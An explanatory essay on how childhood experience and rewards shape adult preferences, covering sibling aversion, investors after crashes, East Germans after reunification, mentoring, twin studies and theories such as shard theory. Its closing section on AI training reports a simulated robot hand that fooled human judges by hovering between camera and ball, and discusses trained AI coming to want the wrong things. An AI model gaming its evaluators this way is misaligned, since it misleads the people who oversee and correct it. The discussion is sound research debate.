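The claim that growing up together tends to reduce attraction has fairly good support, mainly from Taiwan, where families wanted the couples to have children. Shor himself thinks the Taiwanese evidence suggests such an effect even without a taboo. The stronger claim, that growing up together produces disgust, is not well supported. Minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, and hardly any of the kibbutz interviewees felt disgust towards their peers. The two-cue model explains more than its rivals, but nobody can test it by randomly assigning children to households.

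If the model is right, the aversion has diverged from what selection favoured. Avoiding sex with siblings protects a person's children from inherited disease, but the Taiwanese couples had learned to avoid an unrelated spouse with whom they could have had healthy children. Learning that they were unrelated would not have weakened the aversion much if people respond more to years spent together than to beliefs about kinship.

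If habituation is the whole explanation, the loss of attraction has nothing to do with kinship. Habituation alone would then struggle to explain why people who lived with a sibling for longer are also more willing to give that sibling a kidney, unless closeness increases generosity for a separate reason. If the taboo explains most of the aversion, people learn to avoid their siblings as they learn other rules, from what adults condemn. The Taiwanese couples would still have had a preference that didn't fit their situation, but they would have learned it from a rule about brothers and sisters that their parents expected them to set aside when they married.

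## Recession, communism and mentoring: early experience and adult preferences

The Taiwanese couples kept a feeling from childhood after they married, when it no longer fitted. Economists have looked for something similar in adults' attitudes to money and government. Americans who lived through the Great Depression have a reputation for avoiding shares for the rest of their lives. Standard economic models don't allow for this, because they assume that a person's attitude to risk is fixed and that investors learn equally from all available history, whether or not they lived through it.

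### Stock-market returns over a lifetime

For *Depression Babies* (2011), the economists Malmendier and Nagel used surveys of American households' finances from 1960 to 2007. They calculated the stock market's return, after inflation, for every year since the head of each household was born. People who had lived through better returns said they were more willing to take financial risks. They were also more likely to own shares, and those who owned shares put more of their savings into them.

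Much of the evidence comes from comparing generations at different dates. In the 1960s, older Americans had lived through the Depression, while younger ones had seen mostly good years for shares. By the early 1980s, a decade of poor returns had lowered the average return people had experienced, most of all for the young. Relative to the old, young people were keener on shares in the 1960s than in the early 1980s. Age alone can't explain that change, and neither can anything that affected everyone equally in a given year.

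The lifetime average gives some years more weight than others. A year that ended k years ago has the weight

(age − k)^λ / (the sum of the same quantity over all years since birth)

Malmendier and Nagel use the surveys to estimate λ, which sets how fast old experience fades. A value of about 1 roughly reproduces their example, the crash of 2008. For someone aged 30 in 2009, the weight on 2008 is 29 / (1 + 2 + … + 29), or 6.7 per cent. Shares lost 36 per cent in 2008, compared with an average annual gain of 8.2 per cent, so the crash lowered this person's lifetime average return by about three percentage points. They estimate that this made 30-year-olds, of whom only about 20 per cent had owned shares, about six percentage points less likely to own them. The effect on 60-year-olds was half as large.

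The effect fades slowly. In this table the first effect is the researchers' estimate, and the other two assume that the same ratio holds later:

| Year | Age | Weight of 2008 | Effect on the chance of owning shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 30 | 6.7% | −6 points |
| 2019 | 40 | 3.8% | −3.4 points |
| 2039 | 60 | 1.7% | −1.5 points |

When λ is 1, this average equals the value given by the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 2 divided by the person's age. Each year, a 30-year-old's expectation therefore moves a fifteenth of the way toward that year's result, and a 60-year-old's moves a thirtieth of the way.

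People who have lived through a crash may also be poorer, and poorer people buy fewer shares. The researchers adjusted for wealth and income, but such adjustments are never perfect. Better evidence against this explanation is that bad years for shares did not make people less likely to buy bonds, or vice versa. A loss of wealth or greater general caution should have reduced investment in both.

The training signal is less clear. Malmendier and Nagel used returns on the whole market, so a household counts as having experienced a crash even if it owned no shares. Their own losses, a parent's losses, or months of gloomy news could have changed the household members' minds.

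### Tastes or beliefs?

Someone who stops buying shares may have become more averse to risk, or may just expect shares to do badly. Malmendier and Nagel did not try to separate these explanations, though they found that people who had lived through low returns were more pessimistic about future ones. If the investor's beliefs were all that changed, the investor had valued shares as a means to wealth, and should start buying again after seeing a convincing forecast of better returns.

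Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016), in *Description and experience*, brought the question into the laboratory, where they could decide at random who went through a crash. They gave 200 people an imaginary €100 to divide each month between a savings account and a fund that followed the real Spanish stock market from 1999 to 2013, with the dates disguised. Some invested from the start and went through an early crash, in which the fund lost 57 per cent. Others began after it. Two more groups joined much later and saw the earlier prices only on a graph, which either included the crash or left it out. The researchers then compared how much of their money all four groups put into the fund over the last 73 months:

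| Earlier prices | Learned by investing | Learned from a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Included the crash | 22% | 37% |
| Left out the crash | 27% | 38% |

Going through the crash reduced investment by about five points, while seeing it on a graph made almost no difference. But the gap between investors and graph readers was even larger, and it appeared even without the early crash. Investing month by month exposes people to many small losses that are less noticeable on a graph, and these may have discouraged them from investing as much as the crash did. When the researchers inverted the market, so that the crash became a boom, people who had lived through the boom took more risk than those who hadn't.

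In a later experiment, *What makes depression babies different* (2024), the same team paid investors to predict the market accurately and also measured their attitudes to risk. As in the first study, people who had gone through a crash invested less than people who had only read about one, but neither their predictions nor their risk attitudes had discernibly changed. The experiment was designed to test whether tastes or beliefs explained the lower investment, and it supported neither explanation. Perhaps people had stored a low value for the act of buying shares, which could make them buy less without changing their forecasts or their general attitude to risk. Nobody has tested this, and small changes in both tastes and beliefs could also have escaped notice. The stakes were also much smaller than in a real crash, since everyone in the first study earned between €7 and €9.

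People also don't all learn the same thing from the same events. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that people raised in West Germany were more likely to hold shares if they had lived through stronger economic growth. Growth did not predict share ownership among people raised in communist East Germany. There were no shares to buy there, so people learned nothing about shares from a good year for the economy.

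### East Germans after reunification

Between 1945 and 1990, East Germans lived under a regime that redistributed heavily and ran most of the economy. They then joined West Germany's market system almost overnight. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) used this history to test whether a political system shapes what people want from the state. Their data came from a large German survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces".

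In 1997 East Germans were between 15 and 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favor state support. They were also poorer and more often out of work, so they had more to gain from it, but a gap remained after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for this. The gap was widest among older people, who had spent longer under communism. It had narrowed by 2002, and the researchers calculated that it would close within one to two generations.

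When the survey repeated the question in 2017, the gap had nearly stopped narrowing. On support for the sick, it was about 18 points in 1997, 11 in 2002 and 10 in 2017. At the 2002–2017 pace, it would take another 98 years to close. The gaps on support for the old and for people who need care would take 144 and 208 years, though the gap on support for the unemployed was on course to close by about 2025. The longest forecasts aren't credible as literal predictions, but they show how much the first estimate depended on the unusual five years from 1997 to 2002.

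If East Germans had kept closing the same fraction of the gap each year as they did between 1997 and 2002, the gap on support for the sick would have been about three points by 2017. If they learned more slowly with age, as the American investors seemed to, that would explain some of the delay, but not why individuals, on average, hardly moved closer after 2002. Most of the change after that year came from younger people replacing older ones.

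Parents seem to have passed the preference on to their children. Germans born in the 1990s, after the communist regime had gone, were more likely to favour the state if their parents came from the East, wherever they themselves lived.

Sascha Becker and colleagues have questioned whether the division of Germany was a fair experiment. The two regions already differed before the war, and many people who disliked the new regime left before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Either fact could explain why East Germans would have favored the state more from the beginning, but neither easily explains why the gap grew with years spent under communism or why it shrank at first after reunification.

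It is also unclear which part of East German life taught the preference. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions indoctrination, such as school lessons on the virtues of communism. People may just as easily have come to rely on state childcare and pensions and preferred them because they were familiar. If the lessons were responsible, East Germans learned the preference the regime meant to teach and kept it after the regime could no longer reward them for it.

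### A mentor for a year

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to communism or a recession, but in *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned children a milder change in their surroundings, the offer of a mentor for a year. They recruited 590 families in Bonn and Cologne with a child of about eight. Each family had a low income, little education or a single parent. They chose 212 of these families at random to receive the offer. The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, who spent an afternoon a week with the child cooking, visiting the zoo or just talking. They gave no prizes for good behaviour and did not know what the researchers would measure.

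Before and after the programme, the researchers measured what they called prosociality, which combined three things. The children divided tokens, worth real toys, between themselves and a child they would never meet. They said how far they trusted other people, and their mothers rated how considerate they were. The researchers also tested children from better-off families who had no mentor. The table gives the differences as percentages of a standard deviation:

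| Comparison | Just after the year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer children offered a mentor, against poorer children who weren't | +27% | +22% |
| Better-off children, against poorer children not offered a mentor | +23% | +26% |

The average child offered a mentor scored higher than about 61 per cent of those who weren't, which closed the gap with better-off children. A difference of this size would be about four tokens in every hundred in the sharing games. About a quarter of the children offered a mentor never got one, mainly because there were too few volunteers. Kosse and colleagues estimate that the effect on those who did was 40 per cent of a standard deviation, after an average of 23 meetings.

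The children clearly shared more and probably trusted more, but their mothers' ratings showed no reliable difference. The researchers reasonably suggest that mothers' reports are less accurate than the children's choices, though a mother sees her child on many more days than an interviewer does. Trust is partly a belief about other people, so some of the improvement is not a change in what the children wanted.

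Kosse and colleagues think the children became more like their mentors, who scored more than a standard deviation higher on prosociality than the mothers did. They estimate that contact with a more prosocial adult accounts for about 40 per cent of the effect, and more time spent talking and playing together for another 20 per cent. They did not randomise these factors separately, so the breakdown is much less certain than the overall effect. Consistent with their explanation, the programme helped most where mothers were least prosocial, and it had no effect on the children's patience or willingness to take risks, on which mentors and mothers hardly differed.

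Two years is a long follow-up for a trial like this, and later work has tracked the children for longer. Johannes Abeler, Armin Falk and Fabian Kosse found that, about four years after the programme ended, mentored children were still more honest when they could gain by misreporting something only they had seen. ECONtribute's *Mentoring improves educational outcomes for socially disadvantaged children* describes research by Falk, Kosse and Pia Pinger in which mentoring narrowed the gap between richer and poorer families in the choice of secondary school. That result concerns children's schooling rather than what they care about. None of this work has yet followed the children far into adulthood.

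### When an inherited preference is worth keeping

Young Germans with Eastern parents hold a preference suited to a state that no longer exists. Whether copying one's parents is useful depends on how often the world changes, so keeping this preference is not necessarily a failure to learn.

Suppose following the right practice is worth 10, following the wrong one is worth nothing, and the effort of working out the right one from scratch takes away 2. A person who works it out gets 8. A person who copies parents who had it right gets 10 if the right practice is still the same, and nothing if it has changed. If the chance of a change in each generation is p, copying is worth 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 8 when p is below 0.2.

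Copying becomes less useful if everyone does it. With p at 0.1, a practice is worth 9 to the first generation that copies it, 8.1 to the second and 7.3 to the third, because nobody has checked whether it still works. So even in a fairly stable world, some people need to question tradition from time to time.

Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the main prediction in 2021, building on earlier models by anthropologists. They used reconstructed temperatures from the years 500 to 1900 to measure how much the climate varied from one 20-year generation to the next where people's ancestors lived. People whose ancestors lived in a more stable climate now attach more importance to following tradition. In their societies, the rates of women working outside the home, polygamy and cousin marriage have also changed less.

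Countries differ in many ways besides climate, so Giuliano and Nunn also compared people living in the same country. Descendants of immigrants to the United States were more likely to marry within their own group, and to speak its language at home, if their ancestors came from somewhere with a stable climate. Among indigenous peoples in the United States and Canada, groups from more stable climates were more likely to have kept their languages.

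These comparisons make it harder to attribute the pattern to present-day laws or wealth, but they don't explain how respect for tradition could last so long after most families stopped depending on the weather. Neighbouring peoples share much of their history as well as their climate, so there are fewer independent cases than groups. The model also fits farming better than politics, because a family can learn from a drought that it is planting the wrong crop, while reunification gave East Germans no such evidence that they were wrong about who should look after the old.

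### Twins and adopted children

Children might also resemble their parents because they inherit their genes. Researchers estimate the contribution of genes by comparing identical twins, who share practically all of them, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of those that vary. If the correlation between twins is r(identical) in the first case and r(fraternal) in the second, the simplest version of the method gives

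- genes: 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]
- shared upbringing: 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)
- everything else: 1 − r(identical)

If identical twins correlated at 0.4 and fraternal twins at 0.2, genes would account for 40 per cent of the variation and shared upbringing for none. The remaining 60 per cent would come from whatever makes identical twins differ, including different friends, accidents and measurement error.

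In 2009 David Cesarini and colleagues reported an experiment in which Swedish twins chose between gambles and decided how much to give to charity. They attributed about a fifth of the variation in both kinds of choice to genes and found little sign that shared upbringing had an effect. In 2010 Amir Barnea, Henrik Cronqvist and Stephan Siegel reported on the actual investments of some 37,000 Swedish twins. Genes accounted for about a third of the variation in who owned shares and how much they held. Family upbringing influenced young investors, but its effect disappeared as they got older.

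Values and considerate behaviour follow a similar course with age. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin analysed parents' ratings of British twins' kindness and helpfulness. Laura Koenig and colleagues asked American men how religious they were and how religious they had been as boys. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing analysed American twins' opinions on political questions, and the party they identified with:

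| What the researchers measured | Genes | Shared upbringing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, age 2 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| Prosocial behaviour, age 7 | 61% | 3% | 36% |
| Religiousness, as boys | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Religiousness, as men | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Political opinions | 53% | 11% | 36% |
| Political party | 14% | 41% | 45% |

If these figures are right, growing up in the same home leaves adults only slightly more alike in their opinions than their genes alone would make them. Parents influence which party their children support much more than which policies their children favor. Critics of shard theory, a general account of human values as products of reward learning, rely on this kind of evidence.

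The twin method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, the method overstates the role of genes. People also tend to marry those who share their politics, which leads the method to understate the role of genes. Fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genes, and the method attributes some of that similarity to upbringing.

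Studies of adopted children avoid the first assumption, and they find a larger role for the home. Sandra Black and colleagues compared Swedish adoptees' shareholdings with those of their biological and adoptive parents. Among adoptees who had some savings to invest, the adoptive parents' shareholdings were a much better predictor of the adoptees' own, and the link with the biological parents became very weak. Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 American families whose children, some of them adopted, were by then over 30. Parents had passed on most political attitudes partly through genes and partly through upbringing. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, and upbringing for egalitarianism and for placing oneself on the left or right. These families had all passed an adoption agency's checks or volunteered for research, so their homes probably varied less than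 homes in general, which would make upbringing look less important than it is.

### What heritability leaves open

The twin results are a good reason not to treat a simple correlation between parents and children as evidence that parenting shapes children. Genes could explain why more prosocial mothers in the German trial had more prosocial children, and they could also explain the link between gentle parenting and conscience. They cannot explain the effect of the mentors, who were unrelated to the children and were offered by lottery. A trait can be highly heritable and still respond to a new influence, because twin studies measure the differences that existing homes produce, and few of those homes have a student mentor who visits every week.

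Heritability also describes differences between people, not the level they have in common. If every child in a twin study had an equally good mentor, they might all become more generous, yet the estimate for genes could stay the same. Twins who grew up in East Germany all lived under communism, so in a study of them alone, communism would explain none of the variation in their views. Each pair of twins is the same age, so both have lived through the same stock-market returns. Researchers usually adjust for age before comparing twins, which removes most of the effect that Malmendier and Nagel measured.

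Genes can also affect a preference by changing how a person learns. Suppose two investors both expect shares to return 8 per cent a year, then see them lose 36 per cent. One has a learning rate of 0.05 and now expects a return of 5.8 per cent. The other has a learning rate of 0.2 and now expects a loss of 0.8 per cent, so she sells. If learning rates are inherited, each investor's identical twin would do the same, and a twin study would attribute the whole difference between the two families to genes, even though both families expected the same return before the crash.

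## General accounts of how reward becomes value

Several general theories address how people come to want things, such as money, that meant nothing to them at birth. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't explain this, because it takes the size of each reward as given. An inherited learning rate doesn't either, though it may determine how quickly an investor sells after a crash. Rigoli, a psychologist, explains these wants through pairing and imitation. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who study artificial intelligence (AI), ask which thoughts a reward strengthens. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on neuroscience and AI safety, emphasises the innate drives that produce the rewards.

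### Cues that become ends

Rigoli begins with planning, which requires beliefs about what each action leads to and a number for how good each outcome is. He calls the set of these numbers the reward function. In his example, someone in a kitchen believes that opening the fridge has a 0.9 probability of leading to a chocolate bar. The chocolate is worth 10 to her and the fridge itself is worth nothing, so opening the fridge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

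Theories of planning usually assume that evolution supplies the reward function. Rigoli argues that people also learn part of it. One way is conditioned reinforcement, the process that made rats work for a light after the food it signalled had lost its worth. The light gains a stored value while it comes before food, and that value counts as part of the reward function when the rat later plans. Suppose that years of finding food in the fridge give the open fridge a value of 2 in the same way. Opening it is then worth 11 while the chocolate is there, and still worth 2 after she has eaten the last of it and knows that the shelves are empty. Many people have opened a fridge they knew was empty, though habit may explain this instead.

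Rigoli thinks this kind of learning evolved because it saves effort. A chess player can't trace every move through to checkmate, so she tries to win a piece. Someone who treats money as good in itself doesn't have to work out each time what she will buy with it, but she may keep valuing it even if it stops buying anything.

Conditioned reinforcement fits some of the cases well, such as the children's aversion to Mapletoff ice cream. But pairing drawing with a gold star should have made the nursery children keener to draw, whereas those who expected the star became less keen. Pairing also doesn't explain why rats that get sick learn to avoid a taste but not a light, or how growing up together could make people averse to marrying each other.

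### Adopting other people's aims

Rigoli's other route is imitative incentive learning, in which a person infers what someone else wants and begins to want it too. Rigoli suggests that children in Bandura's experiment with the inflatable clown may have concluded that the adult wanted to damage the doll and adopted that aim. This would explain why some of them attacked it in ways the adult had not shown them, which simple copying would not explain.

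Rigoli finds most of the evidence for this process inconclusive. In one experiment, people chose between smaller sums now and larger sums later, first for themselves and then on behalf of a partner. Afterwards, their own choices moved towards the partner's preferences. But the partner had told them after each choice whether it was right, and this approval could have rewarded them for choosing that way. In another experiment, people came to favour a picture after watching someone else choose it. They knew that the pictures led to money, so they may have taken the other person's choice as a hint about which picture to pick. A 2004 study even suggests that the process doesn't occur. Reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it.

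The best evidence comes from a 2008 experiment by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, earning a plastic disc for each correct answer on a task did not improve the children's performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children did to earn them. When they later worked for discs on another task, they did better. Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself, because the children had never seen it lead to anything else.

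That conclusion may be premature. A child who sees classmates collecting discs could reasonably suspect that the discs are good for something, or could dislike being left out. To rule out the first possibility, the researchers would have had to show the children that the discs couldn't be exchanged for anything, then see whether the children still worked to earn them.

Imitative incentive learning could help explain why German children became more like their mentors, who gave no prizes for generosity. It could also explain why young Germans with East German parents favour a larger role for the state. But mentors and parents also reward children with approval, and Rigoli accepts that the effects of imitation and reward are hard to separate in ordinary life. For example, John may want to play basketball because people praised him for playing or because his friends all want to play.

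### From churchgoing to respect for tradition

Both routes work most clearly for things a person can see or hear, such as a light or a plastic disc. Much of what adults care about is more abstract. Rigoli describes a person who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to his parents, and has come to value each of these for its own sake. At some point his brain may identify "respecting tradition" as what they have in common. He would then pursue tradition in situations where nobody had rewarded him for it.

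Rigoli calls this explanation speculative and untested. It also doesn't explain why the person would settle on tradition rather than "pleasing my parents" or "being respectable in this town", which fit the same three habits equally well. These aims would lead to different choices if he moved abroad after his parents' death and had to decide whether to keep a festival that his new neighbours had never heard of.

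An experimenter could test Rigoli's proposal by rewarding people for several choices that share an abstract feature, then offering a new choice that has the feature but none of the familiar details. Maier's experiments with moral dilemmas come fairly close, but participants learned which way of deciding worked as a means to good results. To support Rigoli's proposal, the experiments would have to show that participants value following rules even when doing so no longer brings good results.

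### A baby and a pouch of juice

Pope and Turner call their account shard theory. They use "value" to mean anything that influences a person's decisions in some situations, so a weakness for doughnuts counts. They assume that the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out more or less random. The brain then learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next, and reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it.

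Their main example is a baby who happens to get a sip of apple juice. An innate circuit responds to sugar when she is hungry, and the resulting reward strengthens whatever her brain was doing just beforehand. *Shard Theory*, a 2022 summary by David Udell, suggests a crude mechanism in which the brain credits whatever was active in the last 30 seconds but inactive just before then. This would also strengthen irrelevant movements, but less if they precede juice less often. If reaching for a visible pouch brings juice 80% of the time and kicking a foot precedes juice 5% of the time, their strengths under the Rescorla–Wagner rule would settle near 0.8 and 0.05.

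So far the baby has only a reflex, which does nothing when the pouch is behind her. But she is also learning to predict her surroundings, and eventually she can represent a pouch that she isn't looking at. One day she turns round, sees it, grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens her tendency to turn round when she believes there is juice behind her. After many such episodes, she has a collection of tendencies that steer her towards juice in different situations, which Pope and Turner call a shard. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, applies the idea to friendship. When a friend's smile brings reward, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke.

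As the child learns to plan, her shards in effect bid for and against the plans she considers. The juice shard bids for plans that she expects to lead to juice. It has no reason to bid for reward as such, because she was thinking about juice when the reward came. Suppose that an adult could have a wire put into her brain to stimulate the sugar circuit directly. The numbers here are invented, and adding them up is a simplification:

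| Plan | Juice shard | Friendship shard | Pleasure shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink juice with a friend | +2 | +3 | +1 | +6 |
| Have the wire put in | −2 | −3 | +4 | −1 |

She expects to drink less juice and see less of her friends once she has the wire, so she turns it down. Pope and Turner accept that some people also acquire a shard for pleasure itself. Udell uses the same reasoning to explain why most people avoid heroin even though they know how rewarding it would be.

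Shard theory predicts that people can refuse a reward such as direct brain stimulation most easily before they have tried it. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* recounts experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they were exhausted, ignoring food even when starving. This does not contradict the prediction, because the rats had already felt the stimulation, which would have strengthened their lever pressing. The prediction is plausible for drugs, though many other theories of learning make it too.

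### How closely values depend on the situation

Shard theory implies that a value influences people most in situations like those in which they acquired it. Pope and Turner use this to explain why someone would ruin good shoes to save a child drowning in front of her but wouldn't give the price of the shoes to save a child abroad. In their account, most of the rewards that taught her to help children came when she was with them. The theory can also explain why some people avoid the sweets aisle because they know they will want sweets once they see them.

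Shard theory fits some of the earlier cases well. People ate stale popcorn at the cinema but not in a meeting room, and drug users can lose interest in the drug at a clinic and regain it on the street where they used to buy. The theory is a worse fit for the boys who had obeyed a mild threat and still left the robot alone several weeks later, with a different adult and no threat. Pope and Turner could reply that a shard becomes active in more situations as a person's understanding grows. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory compatible with both narrow and broad values.

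The theory explains the drawing experiment better than simple pairing does. A child who expected a certificate was probably thinking about it while she drew, so the reward would have strengthened her tendency to draw for certificates. When no certificate was on offer, those thoughts would have had little influence on whether she drew. This explains why the certificate failed to increase her drawing, but not why she drew less than children who had never heard of it. Her earlier liking for felt-tip pens should still have been there.

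### Genes and the difficulty of testing shard theory

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that the newborn mind is less blank than shard theory implies. Twin studies suggest that genes account for part of the variation in political and religious views, and that for some traits this share grows with age. Miller argued that if values came from each person's history of rewards, the influence of genes should fade as that history got longer.

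Pope and Turner's supporters can reasonably reply that genes may affect how strongly people respond to innate rewards, or how their brains learn, and so lead them to different values. Mathematical ability is heritable too, even though genes don't contain algebra. Byrnes adds that a child whose temperament would make her sympathetic to authoritarian politics can't adopt such views until she hears of them. As she encounters more ideas with age, her views can come to fit her temperament better, which would make them look more heritable. These replies save the theory by relying more on innate differences, which it barely covers.

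Miller and Turner also disagreed about the fear of death. Turner had argued that genes can't connect a fear circuit directly to the idea of death, because that idea forms in different neurons in each brain. Miller replied that genes don't need to target those neurons, because natural selection keeps whatever helps animals avoid dying, such as the extra eyes with which jumping spiders detect predators behind them. Turner agreed that selection does this, but he was asking how a brain develops a fear of something it has to learn about, which the spider example doesn't explain.

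It is hard to say what would refute shard theory. To predict one person's values, a researcher would need to know what had rewarded her and what she was thinking about each time. Pope and Turner try to show that the theory rules something out. They imagine a claim that tall sunflowers make people timid, and say the theory couldn't explain such an effect because nothing in people's past would have rewarded timidity near sunflowers. A reader replied that it could, since sunflowers might remind people of quiet places. Turner thinks the best way to test the theory is to test its assumptions, for instance by finding out whether evolution built many specialised circuits for particular values. Udell, who supports the research, thought it would probably not work out. He couldn't explain why people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, since the innate reward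 circuits don't improve with age.

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* finds that the theory describes conditioning fairly well but neglects deliberate control and learning from other people. Someone reaching for a carton of juice may stop when she remembers that it belongs to a colleague. She probably learned not to take other people's food by being told, without having to try it. The review points out that a dog raised with the same experiences as a child would end up with quite different values. Pope and Turner acknowledge that they left out imitation and culture, which Rigoli tries to cover in his theory.

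### A sudden craving for salt

An experiment with salt raises a problem for any theory in which value comes only from past rewards. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported on rats that had learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats kept away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over to sniff and nibble it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it and any value stored from past experience would still have been negative.

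Byrnes explains this by dividing the work between two parts of the brain. The rat had learned that the lever meant salt. An innate circuit, which monitors the state of the body, determined how good salt was at that moment:

value now = predicted saltiness × innate value of salt now

If the predicted saltiness is 0.9 and the innate value changes from −1 to +1, the lever's value changes immediately from −0.9 to +0.9. This immediate change doesn't happen with every need. Balleine's rats, for example, kept working for food when they were full, until they had tasted it in that state.

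Byrnes thinks that the whole brain works roughly this way. The cortex and some other regions start out with almost no knowledge and learn throughout life. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits that steer this learning with rewards. He guesses that describing the innate circuits would take thousands of lines of computer code, while listing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Pope and Turner took much of their picture of the brain from him, but he expects the innate part to be more complex than they do.

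### How an innate circuit could recognise a friend

An innate circuit can respond to sugar because the tongue has sugar detectors. It is harder to explain how an innate circuit could respond to a friend's unhappiness, since no baby is born with an idea of that friend. Byrnes proposes that a crude innate detector trains a more sophisticated learned one.

Suppose a circuit in a child's brainstem responds to anything that looks roughly like a face. Elsewhere, a group of cells learns to predict when this circuit will be active, based on whatever the child is thinking. Each time her grandmother visits, the child sees a face while thinking of her grandmother. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction from this thought rises to about 0.89 after ten visits. When her grandmother telephones, the child thinks of her without seeing a face, and the prediction is still 0.89. An innate circuit that receives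 this prediction can now respond to the thought of a person. The genes only needed to connect this innate circuit to the cells that make the prediction, wherever in the brain the idea of her grandmother formed.

But every telephone call without a face should also lower the prediction, to about 0.1 after ten calls. To prevent this, the brain would need some way to learn less from the calls than from the visits.

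Byrnes suggests that innate circuits use signals of this kind to produce two social rewards. The sympathy reward makes it pleasant for people to think that someone they like is happy, and unpleasant to think that person is suffering. The approval reward comes from thinking that someone they admire is pleased with them, even if that person is absent and doesn't know what they have done. For example, a woman who returns excess change to a cashier may feel a little proud because her late father would have approved.

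Some of these steps have better evidence than others. Newborns tend to look towards face-like patterns, and there is strong evidence that the hypothalamus controls drives such as hunger and thirst. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain trains a detector for thoughts about people, and that innate circuits turn its signals into rewards from sympathy and approval, but nobody has identified the neurons that would do this in people. He also says that nobody yet knows what the innate human reward function is.

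Byrnes's account would explain why a child keeps a rule when no adult is watching. It resembles the simulation in which a learner rewarded itself with its caregiver's predicted approval, but that learner's standards stayed fixed after the caregiver was gone. On Byrnes's account, a teenager who begins to admire her friends more than her parents would start to care about different rules.

The same design could explain the aversion between people raised together. One innate circuit might respond to the proposed cues to kinship and train the brain to recognise a person as a sibling. Another would then have to turn that recognition into disgust or indifference. Byrnes's approach could explain almost any preference if it assumed enough innate circuits, so it depends on evidence for each one.

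### What happens when the praise stops

The theories overlap, and a person could learn in all of these ways. They still lead to different expectations about a preference such as the girl's willingness to share:

| | Rigoli | Shard theory | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After rewards stop | Fades as she shares without reward, though it may return elsewhere | Can last, partly because she avoids situations that would weaken it | Lasts while sharing, or the thought of it, satisfies an innate drive |
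| In a new setting | Carries over if she has formed an abstract aim such as generosity | Weaker the less the setting resembles the old one | Carries over if she still thinks of the same people in the same way |
| Innate social drives | Approval is one useful reward among several | A few simple ones are enough, such as pleasure at a smile | Essential |

The entry about avoiding situations comes from Udell, who describes a student turning down a place at a prestigious law school because she fears it would make her selfish. Her present values persist because they lead her to avoid rewards that would strengthen other values. Rigoli notes that people's ethical values tend to form early and change little in adulthood, which doesn't fit easily with fading. He suggests that older people may both acquire and lose incentives less readily.

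The case for innate social drives is fairly strong. Toddlers who received nothing for helping usually kept helping. Byrnes also points to people with psychopathic traits, who can grow up in the same society and get much the same praise and blame as everyone else without coming to care about others. This suggests that ordinary social rewards teach people to care about others only if their brains respond to those rewards, though people with psychopathic traits may also have had worse childhoods. Shard theory and Rigoli's theory can both accept innate social drives, but neither explains how they work.

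An experiment could distinguish between some of these predictions. Suppose a group of children learn to share in their grandmothers' kitchens, where their grandmothers praise them for it. An experimenter later tests some of the children in those kitchens and the others in an unfamiliar room, and reminds half of each group of their grandmothers. If shard theory is right about context, the kitchen should have a large effect on sharing even without the reminder. If Byrnes is right, thinking of the grandmother should have a larger effect than the room. If Rigoli is right, how often each child has shared since the praise stopped should matter.

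### Evolution or childhood as a model for training AI

Pope, Turner and Byrnes study human values partly to learn what an AI system would come to want if people trained it with rewards. Some researchers worry that it would want the wrong things, and often point to evolution. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception. By this analogy, training a system hard towards one goal could easily produce one that cares about something else.

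Pope thinks evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Evolution selected genes that build a brain and its reward circuits, and each child then had to learn everything afresh. AI training adjusts the network itself after each piece of feedback, which is more like how a child's brain learns. AXRP (2023), an interview with Pope, describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. This comparison is more encouraging, because people who are rewarded for kindness often do become kind. Pope and Turner also infer that a trained system need not want reward itself. Udell hopes that even a system with many strange values would keep some human ones, which would influence what it does.

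Learning in childhood starts from reward circuits that evolution adjusted over millions of years. Byrnes compares evolution to the programmers who write a learning system and its reward function, and a human life to the training that follows. In his view, most children learn to care about other people partly because of innate drives that an AI system would lack unless somebody built them in. He therefore expects a powerful system that learns as the brain does, but without such drives, to be as ruthless as a psychopath.

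Critics of Pope and Turner also worry that people training an AI may reward it by mistake. A child lives among people about as clever as she will be, and they often notice when she is only pretending to be kind. But in one well-known experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball because the people judging it thought it had grasped the ball. Turner replies that a mistaken reward doesn't necessarily teach a system to deceive, since it strengthens whatever the system was actually computing at the time. That follows from his theory, but it does little to reassure trainers who can't tell what the system was computing.
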